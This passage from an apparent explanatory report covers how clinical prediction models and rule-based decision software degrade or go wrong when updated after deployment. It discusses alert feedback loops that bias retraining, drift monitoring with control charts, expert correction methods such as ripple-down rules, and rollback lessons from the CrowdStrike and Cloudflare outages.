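| Not flagged | 820 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |

Anyone who checks the model against these records will underestimate its sensitivity. The model identified 80 of the 100 patients in danger, a sensitivity of 80%. But the records contain only 40 deteriorations, and the model flagged 20 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 50%. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance will seem to decline.

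Retraining on these records does more damage, because the new version learns to predict an 11% risk for patients like the 180. That figure is correct only while such patients receive an alert and treatment, and the alert disappears once the new version replaces the old one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem. The old score affects outcomes through the treatment it prompts, so a new score fitted to those outcomes becomes miscalibrated once it replaces the old one.

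If the software alerts doctors when the predicted risk is 20% or higher, a model retrained only on the new records would stop flagging these patients. Keeping the original data delays the failure. With equal amounts of old and new data, the model would predict a risk of 28% and still raise the alert. The figure would fall to 22% after a second round of new data and 19% after a third, so the alert would stop even though no single retraining had looked alarming.

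This applies to models that predict the future. It largely does not affect models that diagnose a disease already present, because treatment cannot change whether the patient had the disease when the scan was taken.

### How large the effect is

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the process with records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from two hospital systems. For the retraining test, they divided records from one system into ten consecutive periods and trained a model to predict death. They ran the model on the next period and relabeled some correctly predicted deaths as survivals, as if doctors had acted in time. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated these steps. After each retraining, they reset the alert threshold so the model would catch 90% of deaths.

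Even when the simulated doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. False alarms rose from 56 to 73 of every 100 patients who would survive. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the 1,000-patient example. The average drop in specificity across all the retrainings was smaller, from 60% to 48%. In the final paper, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

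Prevented deaths caused only part of this loss. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive, to represent neglect by staff who trusted the model too much. Most patients in intensive care survive, so this 1% could be a substantial number compared with 5% of the predicted deaths.

One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, which prevented some deaths. A new model trained on the resulting patient records to predict death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A hospital that retrains only one of its models therefore needs to know how its other models have affected the data.

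Tests on systems in real use are scarce. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinician already expected the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30, and disagreed in 34. More action followed the alerts that clinicians agreed with.

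The researchers then modelled what retraining would do. In the scenario closest to what they had observed, about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome. Each retraining changed the model's ability to rank patients by risk by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time.

In the 1,000-patient example, 75% of correct alerts prevent a deterioration, far more than CHARTwatch's 10%. At 10%, the recorded risk of the flagged patients would be 40% instead of 44%, and one retraining would do little harm. However, Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss of ranking ability, 9.5%, with an even lower rate of prevented deaths. Their simulated neglect may explain part of the difference. A hospital should therefore simulate retraining on its own data before allowing it, as Vaid and colleagues recommend.

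### False alarms that come true

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that wrongly predicts an intensive-care patient will die. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the records. The next version of the model learns from this death and makes more errors of the same kind. Its accuracy, measured against these records, can still hold steady or improve.

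Adam and colleagues tested this on about 31,000 intensive-care records, retraining their models on each year's data in turn. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death, so their results are an upper limit, not a forecast. Under that assumption, models that raised more false alarms at the start deteriorated faster. At a false alarm rate of 20%, complex neural networks also deteriorated more than a simple statistical model because they could better learn the false deaths. In a test on income data, frequent retraining did little extra harm if the developer kept the original data, but considerable harm if old data dropped out as new data arrived.

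Silent running before release cannot reveal this problem, because a prediction that doctors never see cannot change their treatment.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients while still ranking them correctly by risk. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a model predicts survival after radiotherapy. With treatment, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive a year, compared with 40% of those with fast-growing ones. Doctors conclude that treatment is not worth the side effects for the second group and stop offering it, and survival in that group falls to 20%. A chart of the model's ranking ability would then show an improvement, because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

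A calibration chart would show a change, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. But calibration also changes when an alert succeeds. In the 1,000-patient example, the model predicted a 44% risk of deterioration and 11% deteriorated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has made no difference to outcomes. So a calibration chart can't establish by itself whether a model is helping, whether the chart changes or stays steady. The hospital also has to know what doctors did in response to the model's predictions.

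### What the remedies cost

Recording the response is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it. For each prediction, the hospital stores which version of the model made it, whether a doctor saw it, and what treatment followed. These records don't show whether the doctor would have given the same treatment without seeing the prediction. Adam and colleagues suggest asking a doctor for an opinion before and after showing the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, since doing it for everyone would disrupt work. Vaid and colleagues think a hospital that doesn't keep records of predictions and treatments should stop using such models until it can.

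With these records, a developer can leave affected patients out of the retraining data. Dropping every flagged patient worked best of the methods Adam and colleagues tried on intensive-care data. Colacci and colleagues dropped only flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. Both methods distort the data. In the 1,000-patient example, dropping all 180 flagged patients removes nearly everyone at high risk. Dropping only the 160 who stayed well leaves 20 flagged patients, all of whom deteriorated, so flagged patients would appear to have a 100% risk. Either way, the developer has to keep data from before the model was in use. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, leaving patients out did not fully restore the lost performance.

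Causal adjustment uses statistics to estimate what would have happened without treatment. It can draw on the flagged patients whom doctors did not treat, but these tend to be the healthier ones. Suppose doctors treated 120 of the 180 flagged patients, and 12 of the other 60 deteriorated. The untreated patients' risk was 20%, less than half the true figure of 44% for the whole group. An adjustment can correct for this only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices. If a doctor withheld treatment because a patient "looked well" but did not record that reason, the estimate will be too low. Feng and colleagues warn that in continuous monitoring, such assumptions have to hold at every point in time.

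In independent outcome review, experts who have not seen the predictions read the records and decide whether each patient was really in danger. Feng and colleagues cite a project to update a model that predicts delirium, in which the people assessing patients did not know the model's predictions. This kind of review suits the problem Adam and colleagues studied. When they kept half of the false alarms from being wrongly recorded as deaths, the model deteriorated less than when they raised the threshold to halve the number of false alarms. But reviewers are expensive, and they can't always tell whether a treated patient would have deteriorated without treatment. The notes may also mention the alert, so someone has to remove those passages first.

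The most reliable remedy is a comparison group. The software makes predictions for every patient but withholds them from doctors for a randomly chosen group, whose outcomes show how well the model predicts when nobody acts on its predictions. Feng and colleagues consider this the best method statistically, but add that its ethics need examining and that hospitals usually allow only minor departures from standard care in this kind of work.

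### Withholding a useful alert

If the hospital in the example withheld the alert from 10% of flagged patients, 18 people would go without it. About 8 of them would deteriorate instead of 2, which means 6 avoidable deteriorations. The hospital would also learn very little, because with 18 patients the estimated risk could plausibly lie anywhere between about 21% and 67%. Narrowing that to within 7 percentage points of the true figure would take about 180 patients and cause 60 avoidable deteriorations. Most ethics committees would rightly refuse to allow that.

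With an alert like CHARTwatch, withholding alerts for 180 flagged patients might lead to 8 additional deteriorations instead of 60. But the hospital also needs a comparison group less, because its records are less distorted, so the information gained by withholding alerts rises with the harm it does.

Withholding an alert is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether it helps. A hospital can introduce a new alert, or a major update to one, on a few wards at a time and compare them with the wards still waiting, which takes nothing away from anyone. It can also withhold the alert only from patients just above the threshold, for whom its value is most doubtful, although this shows little about the sickest patients. If there are too few staff to respond to every alert, choosing at random among patients of similar risk may also be fair.

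A hospital could instead switch the alert off for everyone for a short period. This is simpler to run, but illness and staffing vary with the season, so the periods with and without the alert may not be comparable. It can also be more dangerous than never having had the alert, because staff may have come to assume that a patient without an alert is safe. They need to know when the alert is off or, if the software withholds alerts patient by patient, that the absence of an alert is not evidence of safety.

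### What to chart

Since no single measure is enough, a hospital has to watch several.

| Measure | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts per day, for each alert | The same day | A changed code or a damaged rule | Errors that leave the total unchanged |
| The model's inputs, including missing values | The same day | A new laboratory test or a broken data feed | A change in what the inputs mean for a patient's risk |
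| Treatment after each alert | Hours or days later | Staff who ignore an alert or follow it blindly | Whether the treatment was necessary |
| Predicted risks against outcomes | Days to months later | A change in how the inputs relate to outcomes | Whether the model failed or treatment worked |

When an outcome takes a long time to observe, Feng and colleagues suggest charting an earlier one as well. A hospital using a model that predicts 30-day survival, for example, could also check how well the model predicts 5-day survival. The earlier outcome need not be a perfect substitute, because it is only meant to prompt an investigation.

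Next, the hospital works out how much each measure normally varies. All models make some errors, and alert counts rise and fall by chance, so an alarm at every dip would soon exhaust the staff who respond. Feng and colleagues recommend control charts, which factories have long used to separate ordinary variation from a real change. One type, the cumulative sum chart, adds up shortfalls that are too small to stand out on any single day.

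The amiodarone alert is a good illustration. From the researchers' totals, it should have appeared about 28 times a day and actually appeared about 20 times. A chart for detecting such a drop could use this rule:

new total = old total + (28 − 4 − today's alerts), but never less than 0

The 4 allows for ordinary variation. On a normal day with 28 alerts, the total falls by 4 or stays at 0. With 20 alerts a day, the total rises by 4 each day, and an alarm with a limit of 25 sounds on the seventh day. The hospital should test the limit on past data to see how often chance alone would set off the alarm, and should allow for quiet weekends, as Wright and colleagues did in their estimate.

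At Brigham the count began to fall only after a year, and then gradually, so a chart would have taken much longer than seven days to reveal the drop, though probably much less than three years. The expected figure must also stay fixed until a person approves a new one. If the software kept resetting that figure to the average of recent months, it would treat the slow decline as normal.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated model that forecasts low blood pressure. After 30 patients, they slightly changed the average blood pressure and more strongly changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The alarm sounded five patients later. Real changes are often subtler, and the simulation did not include doctors treating patients in response to the forecasts.

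### When to raise the alarm

AEGIS, the software that sorts retrained models into categories from approval to rejection, has a separate alarm for the version in use. In one test by Afdideh and colleagues, the version in use failed on an unusual batch of 100 patients, but its proposed replacement passed every check. AEGIS approved the replacement and raised the alarm. In another test, the replacement also failed, which left the hospital with no safe version to run. A system with only one signal could not distinguish these situations, although the second is much more urgent.

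AEGIS also calculates a drift score, which measures how far the inputs from new patients differ from the reference data. Afdideh and colleagues tested it on real patients from two hospitals, one of which had supplied the reference data. At the preset limit for minor drift, it raised no false alarms in batches from that hospital. But it flagged none of the batches of 100 patients from the other hospital, 11% of the batches of 200, and all of the batches of 500. A small hospital might need months to collect 500 patients, so it would have to accept either that delay or more false alarms.

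The drift score would also miss the problem in the 1,000-patient example. It would stay at zero because the patients look the same as before and only their recorded outcomes have changed. AEGIS's fixed test set, which is never used for training, is a better defence. If the hospital collected that set before the model went into use, a retrained version that had learnt to ignore the 180 flagged patients would miss similar patients in the test and fail. However, a fixed set becomes outdated as patients and treatments change. So far Afdideh and colleagues have tested AEGIS only on stored data, not in a working hospital.

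### Who can stop further updates

When monitoring raises an alarm, someone needs the authority to act on it. Feng and colleagues want each hospital to have a unit for this work that includes clinicians, statisticians and computer staff. They expect the unit to share the work with the supplier, which can learn from many hospitals at once but has a conflict of interest in judging its own product. They therefore want an independent body to do the monitoring that regulators rely on. If a model's performance declines at many hospitals, they want the regulator to be able to suspend its licence.

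Stopping further updates within a hospital should be easy, because the current version keeps running and a mistaken stop usually only delays updates. The software can therefore stop its own updates whenever a chart crosses its limit, and any member of the monitoring unit should be able to stop them without waiting for a committee. Switching off the version in use is a bigger step, because patients lose whatever protection it gives. A senior clinician should make that decision, and one should always be on call.

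Restarting updates should require more authority than stopping them. Before the unit allows a restart, someone has to find out why the alarm sounded. If the cause was a renamed code, retraining would train the model to work around a fault that a person could fix. If the alarm sounded because treatment was succeeding, retraining would train the model to predict low risk for patients who had been in danger until they were treated.

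## Letting operators add what they know

When doctors start dismissing an alert, a chart can show the monitoring unit that something has changed, but often only the doctors know what. For example, the ward's blood samples may now wait hours for a courier, which can raise the potassium readings, or a patient may have stopped taking a tablet because it caused dizziness, and nobody recorded it. An update can account for these facts only if staff can enter them into the system.

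More data will not always make up for this. Webb (1996) points out in *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts* that a learning program can use only the attributes it is given. If a good model depends on whether a patient can swallow tablets, and the record has no field for that, retraining won't help until a person notices the gap and adds the field. Experts also know the setting, so they can tell when a technically correct answer will be unacceptable to the people who have to use it. The program, in turn, may find patterns that experts overlook out of habit or prejudice.

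### Overrides without reasons

In the earlier example of prescribing software, an update applied a drug's maximum dose for one illness to every use of the drug. Suppose doctors dismiss the resulting warning 40 times in a month. In 25 cases, the doctor is treating another illness, for which a higher dose is standard, so the table needs a second maximum. In 10 cases, the patient has tolerated the dose for years, so the software should stop repeating the warning. In the other 5, the doctor is in a hurry and the warning is correct, so nothing should change.

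If the override button stores only a click, the person who maintains the table sees 40 identical overrides. If they respond in the obvious way, by raising the maximum for everyone, the 5 patients who needed the warning will not get one. Software that learns from clicks could make the same mistake without any person making the decision.

Asking for a reason for overriding a warning doesn't help much if the choices are poor. Across 10 clinical sites, researchers found 177 different reasons for overriding drug-interaction warnings, according to PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Many of the listed reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. A short menu would be more useful if each entry pointed to a different repair, such as "standard dose for this illness" or "patient already tolerates this dose".

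Free-text comments can hold facts that menu options don't cover, but somebody has to read them. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had a language model summarise a year of comments on alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to see whether the summaries could help improve the alerts. Such a summary should link to the original comments, because a summary of common complaints could easily leave out a pharmacist's only comment about a wrong limit for a rare drug.

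### Ripple-down rules

Even when an override is well explained, someone has to turn it into a change. With ripple-down rules, a method that Compton and Jansen introduced in 1988, the expert who notices the error also makes the correction. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the method to a Sydney medical institute whose software added comments to blood test reports to help family doctors interpret them. The software was hard to maintain because experts struggle to state general rules. But given a particular case, they can readily say which conclusion is right and which features justify it.

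With this method, experts therefore add knowledge only when the software gets a case wrong. The expert enters the right conclusion and picks a feature that distinguishes the case from the earlier one that led to the misapplied rule. The software adds this as an exception and leaves the old rule in place.

This invented example concerns thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which usually rises when the thyroid makes too little of its own hormone. The software starts with only a default, which is to make no comment.

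Patient A is in hospital with a broken hip and has a high TSH. The software produces no comment, so the pathologist enters "suggests an underactive thyroid" and selects "TSH is high" as the reason. The software stores this as rule 1, together with patient A's case.

Patient B, who lives at home, also has a high TSH but started taking thyroid tablets two weeks ago. Rule 1 produces the wrong comment, because TSH takes weeks to settle. The software shows patient B's results beside patient A's. The pathologist selects the recent tablets as the difference, and this becomes rule 2.

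Patient C is in intensive care, recovering from a severe illness, and has a high TSH. Such a recovery can temporarily raise TSH in people with a healthy thyroid. The pathologist enters a new comment and selects "in hospital" as its condition. Patient A was also in hospital, so the software displays patient A's case and warns that the comment on it would change. The pathologist still thinks patient A's comment was right, and narrows the condition to "in intensive care".

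| Rule | When the software tries it | Condition | Comment on the report | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | TSH is high | Suggests an underactive thyroid | Patient A |
| 2 | If rule 1 applies | Started thyroid tablets in the past six weeks | Too early to judge the dose; repeat later | Patient B |
| 3 | If rule 1 applies and rule 2 does not | In intensive care | May reflect severe illness; repeat after recovery | Patient C |

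The last rule that applies determines the comment. The pathologist entered the information into the system, checked the effect of the change and corrected the error in one sitting, without a programmer.

The check caught the overly broad condition partly by luck. If patient A had lived at home, "in hospital" would have passed the check, and every hospital patient with a high TSH would have lost the thyroid comment unless rule 2 applied. The software compares a new rule only with the cases that prompted earlier rules, and here there were only two such cases. A laboratory could strengthen the check by running each new rule on last month's reports and listing every comment that changes.

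Exceptions can also pile up. In a later version of the method, one report can receive several comments, and the same wrong comment can arise in more than one way, so the expert may have to correct it repeatedly. Richards reports that experts usually reach a precise enough rule after two or three cases, and that commercial versions automatically copy a correction to the other places where the comment arises. Adding exceptions is a poor way to handle a change that affects every rule. If a new TSH test gives higher readings, someone should redefine "high" instead of correcting each wrong comment as it appears.

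### Two decades in pathology laboratories

The first such system in routine use, PEIRS, went into service around 1990. A staff pathologist added more than 950 rules to it in nine months as part of their normal job. By 2009, according to Richards, 14 laboratories had built about 100 sets of rules with a commercial successor, which had processed some 30 million patient reports. A new rule took an expert about a minute on average, even in sets with thousands of rules. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analyses the supplier's usage logs, which also show experts adding knowledge for years, at a speed that did not depend on the set's size or age.

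These figures show that busy experts will keep a system up to date if it takes a minute at a time, but not how often the comments were right. Beamtree (2023), which sells the RippleDown software, reports that 12 laboratories sent out 85.4% of 7.5 million reports in 2011 without a manual check. Pathologists had written rules to decide which results still needed one. But that percentage measures the work saved, and a laboratory with careless rules could reach the same figure.

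Richards describes two additions that address accuracy. One counts how often each rule has applied and how often the pathologist accepted the result, which gives a rough error rate for each rule. This rate will be too low if pathologists accept comments by reflex. The other addition warns the pathologist when a case has a value outside the range on record for that conclusion. For example, a rule that has worked for adults would prompt a warning when the first newborn's sample arrived.

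### Explanatory debugging

Many systems learn from data instead of applying rules that people wrote, so there may be no single wrong rule to correct. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposes that such a system explain each prediction and let the user correct the system by editing the explanation.

They built a program called EluciDebug that sorted messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. It started with only 10 sorted messages and relied on 10 words. A panel showed every word it used and how strongly each word pointed to either folder. Users could add or remove words, drag a bar to change a word's importance, sort messages themselves, and undo any edit to the words. After each action, arrows showed which figures had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked every message whose predicted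 folder had changed, so users could see what else a correction had affected.

The program treats a word's importance as a frequency:

share of a word in a folder = (real occurrences + extra occurrences) ÷ (the same sum for all words)

Dragging the bar up adds extra occurrences. If "goalie" has appeared 4 times in hockey messages, a user can add 4 more to double its count. But once it has appeared 400 times, those 4 extra occurrences would hardly matter, and ordinary learning would have erased the correction. EluciDebug therefore increases the extra occurrences in proportion, to 400 in this case.

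Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version that only let them sort messages.

| | Full program | Sorting only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy at the end (F1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
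| Accuracy if the model uses all words (F1) | 0.87 | 0.94 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed messages and false matches. Users of the full program achieved about twice as much with each action. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program made its predictions, so making corrections was associated with a better understanding of how it worked.

The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. When the researchers let the model use every word in the sorted messages, the people who had only sorted messages ended up with the better model, because they had supplied almost four times as many examples. Their model was never better when both groups had taken the same number of actions. A hospital should therefore collect plain examples where they are easy to get, and ask experts for reasons where cases are rare or time is short. EluciDebug also used a model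 simple enough to explain completely, and Kulesza and colleagues leave open whether the approach would suit other models.

Both EluciDebug and Webb's program, The Knowledge Factory, protect what a person has entered from later automatic learning. In Webb's program, the learning software will not modify a rule that an expert has marked as high quality, but it may refine one marked as intermediate. Without such protection, an update could undo a person's correction. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. But protection also preserves an expert's mistakes and outdated facts, so each protected entry should have an owner and a review date.

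### Correcting systems built on language models

Recent systems use language models to turn a correction into a reusable rule. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes software that answers doctors' questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. Some questions ask for facts that the table contains only indirectly, such as which platinum drug a combination includes. The software selects the trials with a database query and, where it can, works out these facts with a short program that people can inspect. When an expert corrects an answer, the software stores a new query or program for later questions.

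In the main test, the researchers simulated the expert by supplying the right answers to 299 questions. On 1,201 other questions, the F1 score for the derived facts rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The share of correct values also rose, from 84.1% to 90.5%, on trials that the corrections had not covered. For questions about dosing schedules, F1 rose from 21.0% to 93.1%.

Before the corrections, the software correctly answered all 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels. Afterwards, it applied a rule it had learnt for a neighbouring group of questions, and its score on the anti-VEGF questions fell to 5.9%. The overall gain hid this failure. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule, but an approver who saw only the rule and the questions it was meant for could still miss such an error. Ripple-down rules limit this danger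 because an exception takes effect only where the rule it corrects would have applied.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a safer way to approve a rule. A language model drafts the rule, such as one requiring a receipt for expense claims above 500 francs. A checking program then runs the draft on cases hidden from the model and lists any that passed before and now fail. The model gets a limited number of attempts to repair the draft, but only a person can adopt it. This check would have exposed the fault if the hidden cases had included a few anti-VEGF questions.

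*RuleChef* (2026) also uses a language model to turn experts' feedback into rules that people can edit, and measures each change on held-out data. When two rules conflict, it favors the one with higher precision on that data (the share of its matches that are right). This is sensible for common cases, but an expert's rule for a rare disease may match only two or three held-out cases, too few to judge it fairly.

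Experts can also add knowledge without changing the model. In *RvLLM*, they write constraints for their field, and software checks the language model's outputs against those constraints as the model runs. This avoids the difficulty of editing a fact in the model's weights, but it catches only errors that the experts wrote constraints for.

### When an override is poor evidence

An override shows that a person and a machine differed, but not which was right. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish several causes, using breast cancer diagnosis as an example. A doctor may copy the wrong treatment history into an assessment, which is a mistake. The software may misread an image, which is a malfunction. Or the two may disagree because the doctor sees no cancer, the software reports early-stage cancer, and the evidence could support either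 conclusion. Only the malfunction is a clear reason to correct the software. Learning from the doctor's mistake would make the software worse, and resolving the disagreement requires more evidence.

Kempt and colleagues regard such conflicts as opportunities to improve. They also worry that doctors who disagree with a machine will increasingly have to justify themselves, and so become reluctant to make independent diagnoses. This complicates the advice to record reasons, because if overriding requires a paragraph of explanation and accepting requires one click, tired doctors will accept more, and the records will overstate how often they agree with the machine. One brief question is a reasonable limit, with a fuller interview about a sample of both overrides and acceptances.

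Agreement can also mislead because people may have learnt their answers from the machine. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this with a mathematical model and experiments in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*. AI advice made people more accurate individually, but it also made their answers more alike and left them with less knowledge that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experiments, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

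Suppose three pharmacists each judge 80% of dose limits correctly and make their errors independently. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. Now suppose advice from software raises each pharmacist's accuracy to 85% but leads all three to make the same errors. The majority vote is then right only 85% of the time, so the committee is less accurate than before even though each pharmacist is more accurate.

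Later updates also get worse. If the software learns from the pharmacists' corrections, it gains less once their judgments have come to match its advice. And if it counts their agreement as independent confirmation, it gives its own earlier advice extra weight. The loss would be hard to notice because disagreements would become rarer, which would look like progress.

Fügener and colleagues found that personalised advice worked well for individuals and for groups. Another option is to get a person's judgement before the machine's. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person makes a first decision, which stands if the machine's decision matches. If it doesn't, a second person decides, whose time costs money. Because the first decisions are made without the machine's advice on screen, they are better material for an update than decisions made with it. They are still not completely independent,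 since someone who has used the software for years may have come to decide as it does.

*How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Fügener and colleagues, warns that once people agree on what an AI should know, they may make less use of their different perspectives. A committee that agrees on a dose limit should therefore store the minority's reasons beside it, because a later reviewer may find that the minority was right about elderly patients.

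### Whose knowledge gets in

A reporting channel may be open to everyone and still carry mainly the knowledge of senior staff. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that this weakens control. A system can track the relevant people's reasons only if those reasons reach it, and they may not if others unfairly discount what some of those people say. Philosophers call this unfair discounting epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things.

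Pozzi and Santoni de Sio discuss an AI system that helps doctors manage patients' pain. Suppose such a system gives a patient a high risk score for misusing painkillers. The patient explains that the extra prescriptions followed two operations, but the doctor trusts the score more and doesn't record the explanation. The next version of the system then learns from a record that omits it. A manager can dismiss a doctor's knowledge in the same way by treating every departure from the score as an error.

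Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that inviting patients and staff to take part may not be enough, because people with less power can speak without anyone acting on what they say. Superficial participation can become a subtle form of exploitation. They conclude that hospitals and developers have to address who holds power over the design and use of these systems, which demands much more than a better form. A modest first step is to start recording patients' reasons. AHRQ (2024), the agency behind the patient-safety website, includes literature on why patients decline medical advice in its classification of override reasons for patient-centred software.

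An open channel also lets in errors, duplicates, grudges and attempts to silence a useful alert. Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge that users' feedback can make predictions worse. Some filtering is unavoidable, but each method tends to lose a different kind of knowledge.

| Filter | What it keeps out | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Only senior staff may propose changes | Many beginners' mistakes | What nurses, night staff and patients notice |
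| A change needs several similar reports | One person's error or grudge | Problems with rare drugs and small groups of patients |
| The change must pass on past cases | Rules that break answers known to be right | Knowledge that past records lack or contradict |
| Experts judge the reason without seeing who gave it | Deference to rank | Details that only the reporter's role explains; prejudices the experts share survive |

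Testing on past cases would favour the old score in the painkiller example, because the past records contain the doctor's view but not the patient's. So although this test looks the most neutral, a well-argued report that fails it should go to a person instead of being closed.

A hospital can accept reports freely while strictly controlling which ones change its stored knowledge. Anyone, including a patient, could submit a reason. A reviewer would then look for evidence, someone would draft a rule, and the rule would have to pass its tests before it affected other patients. Filtering reports after they are submitted takes more staff time, but rejected reports stay on file, so someone can reopen one if a second report or a later injury gives them reason to.

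The hospital should also count how many reports from doctors, from nurses and from patients lead to a change. If nurses' reports rarely do, somebody outside the original panel should reread a sample of the rejected ones with the job titles removed. A difference between the groups doesn't prove unfairness, since they may report different problems.

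## Containing and reversing a faulty update

Some faulty updates pass every test. Suppose a new version of the dose table contains a wrong maximum, and a pharmacist notices it three weeks after release. Correcting the number takes a minute, but by then every ward may have a copy, and doctors may have changed dozens of doses because of it. The hospital needs a procedure that begins before the release:

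1. Release the update to a few users first, and wait.
2. If something goes wrong, stop the update from spreading, and stop whatever produces new copies of it.
3. Return to a version that is known to work (a rollback), or switch the function off.
4. Correct the source of the fault, so that the next update doesn't bring it back.
5. Find the decisions people made while the fault was active, and put right those that can still be put right.

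Diagnosis mostly belongs in the fourth step. A team can withdraw an update without knowing exactly why it fails, and people are exposed to the fault until the team withdraws the update.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. Customers received two kinds of update. New versions of the program, called the sensor, came out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing suspicious behaviour, called "Rapid Response Content", came separately. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the delay that customers set applied only to the sensor. A hospital that stayed two versions behind still received new content files as soon as CrowdStrike released them.

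CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to sensor version 7.11, released that February. The definition of a new type of content listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed the mismatch because in the tests and the first four releases the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up a value for it. On 19 July a new file put a specific condition in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. A checking program had approved the file because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values.

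CrowdStrike relied partly on the success of four earlier releases when it sent out the faulty update without a staged rollout. But the files in those releases all had a wildcard in the last field, so their success wasn't evidence that a file without one would be safe.

CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but someone had to go to each computer that had already crashed and fix it by hand.

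The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by probing their internet-facing services from outside. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly concerned patient care, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. This method cannot establish whether any patient was harmed. It also cannot establish that CrowdStrike caused every outage, but one measure of failures rose from about 6 a day in the previous fortnight to 128 on 19 July.

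CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages as well, waiting after each stage and rolling the update back if problems appear. Customers can choose where and when they receive updates, and can subscribe to release notes. Delaying an update can leave computers less able to detect new kinds of attack. A hospital might accept updates immediately on office computers and some hours later on the computers that run its wards.

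The right waiting time depends on how quickly a fault would show. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a wrong dose limit is not. If the limit affects one prescription in 1,000, and the first ward writes 200 prescriptions a day, it takes 15 days for the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing even once, and someone still has to recognise it.

### Stopping the process that makes the updates

When software produces updates on a schedule, withdrawing the latest one is not enough. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists the traits to consider. Software formerly regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network.

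Cloudflare (2025) describes a faulty automated update on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed some permissions in a database. The query that built a file for the network's software then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew beyond the 200 traits that the software could hold. The software crashed, and websites began returning errors at 11:28. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. As a result, the network recovered and then failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack.

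At 14:24 they stopped the software from generating new files and replaced the faulty file with an earlier one. By 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. If they had replaced the file without stopping the software, its next run could have overwritten the replacement within five minutes. A hospital has the same problem if a pharmacist corrects a dose in the evening and an automatic import restores the wrong one overnight.

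Finding the cause took almost three hours, and restoring the file then took minutes. A single list of recent changes would help in such a search, provided it includes changes made by software and changes that seem unrelated, such as the change to the database permissions.

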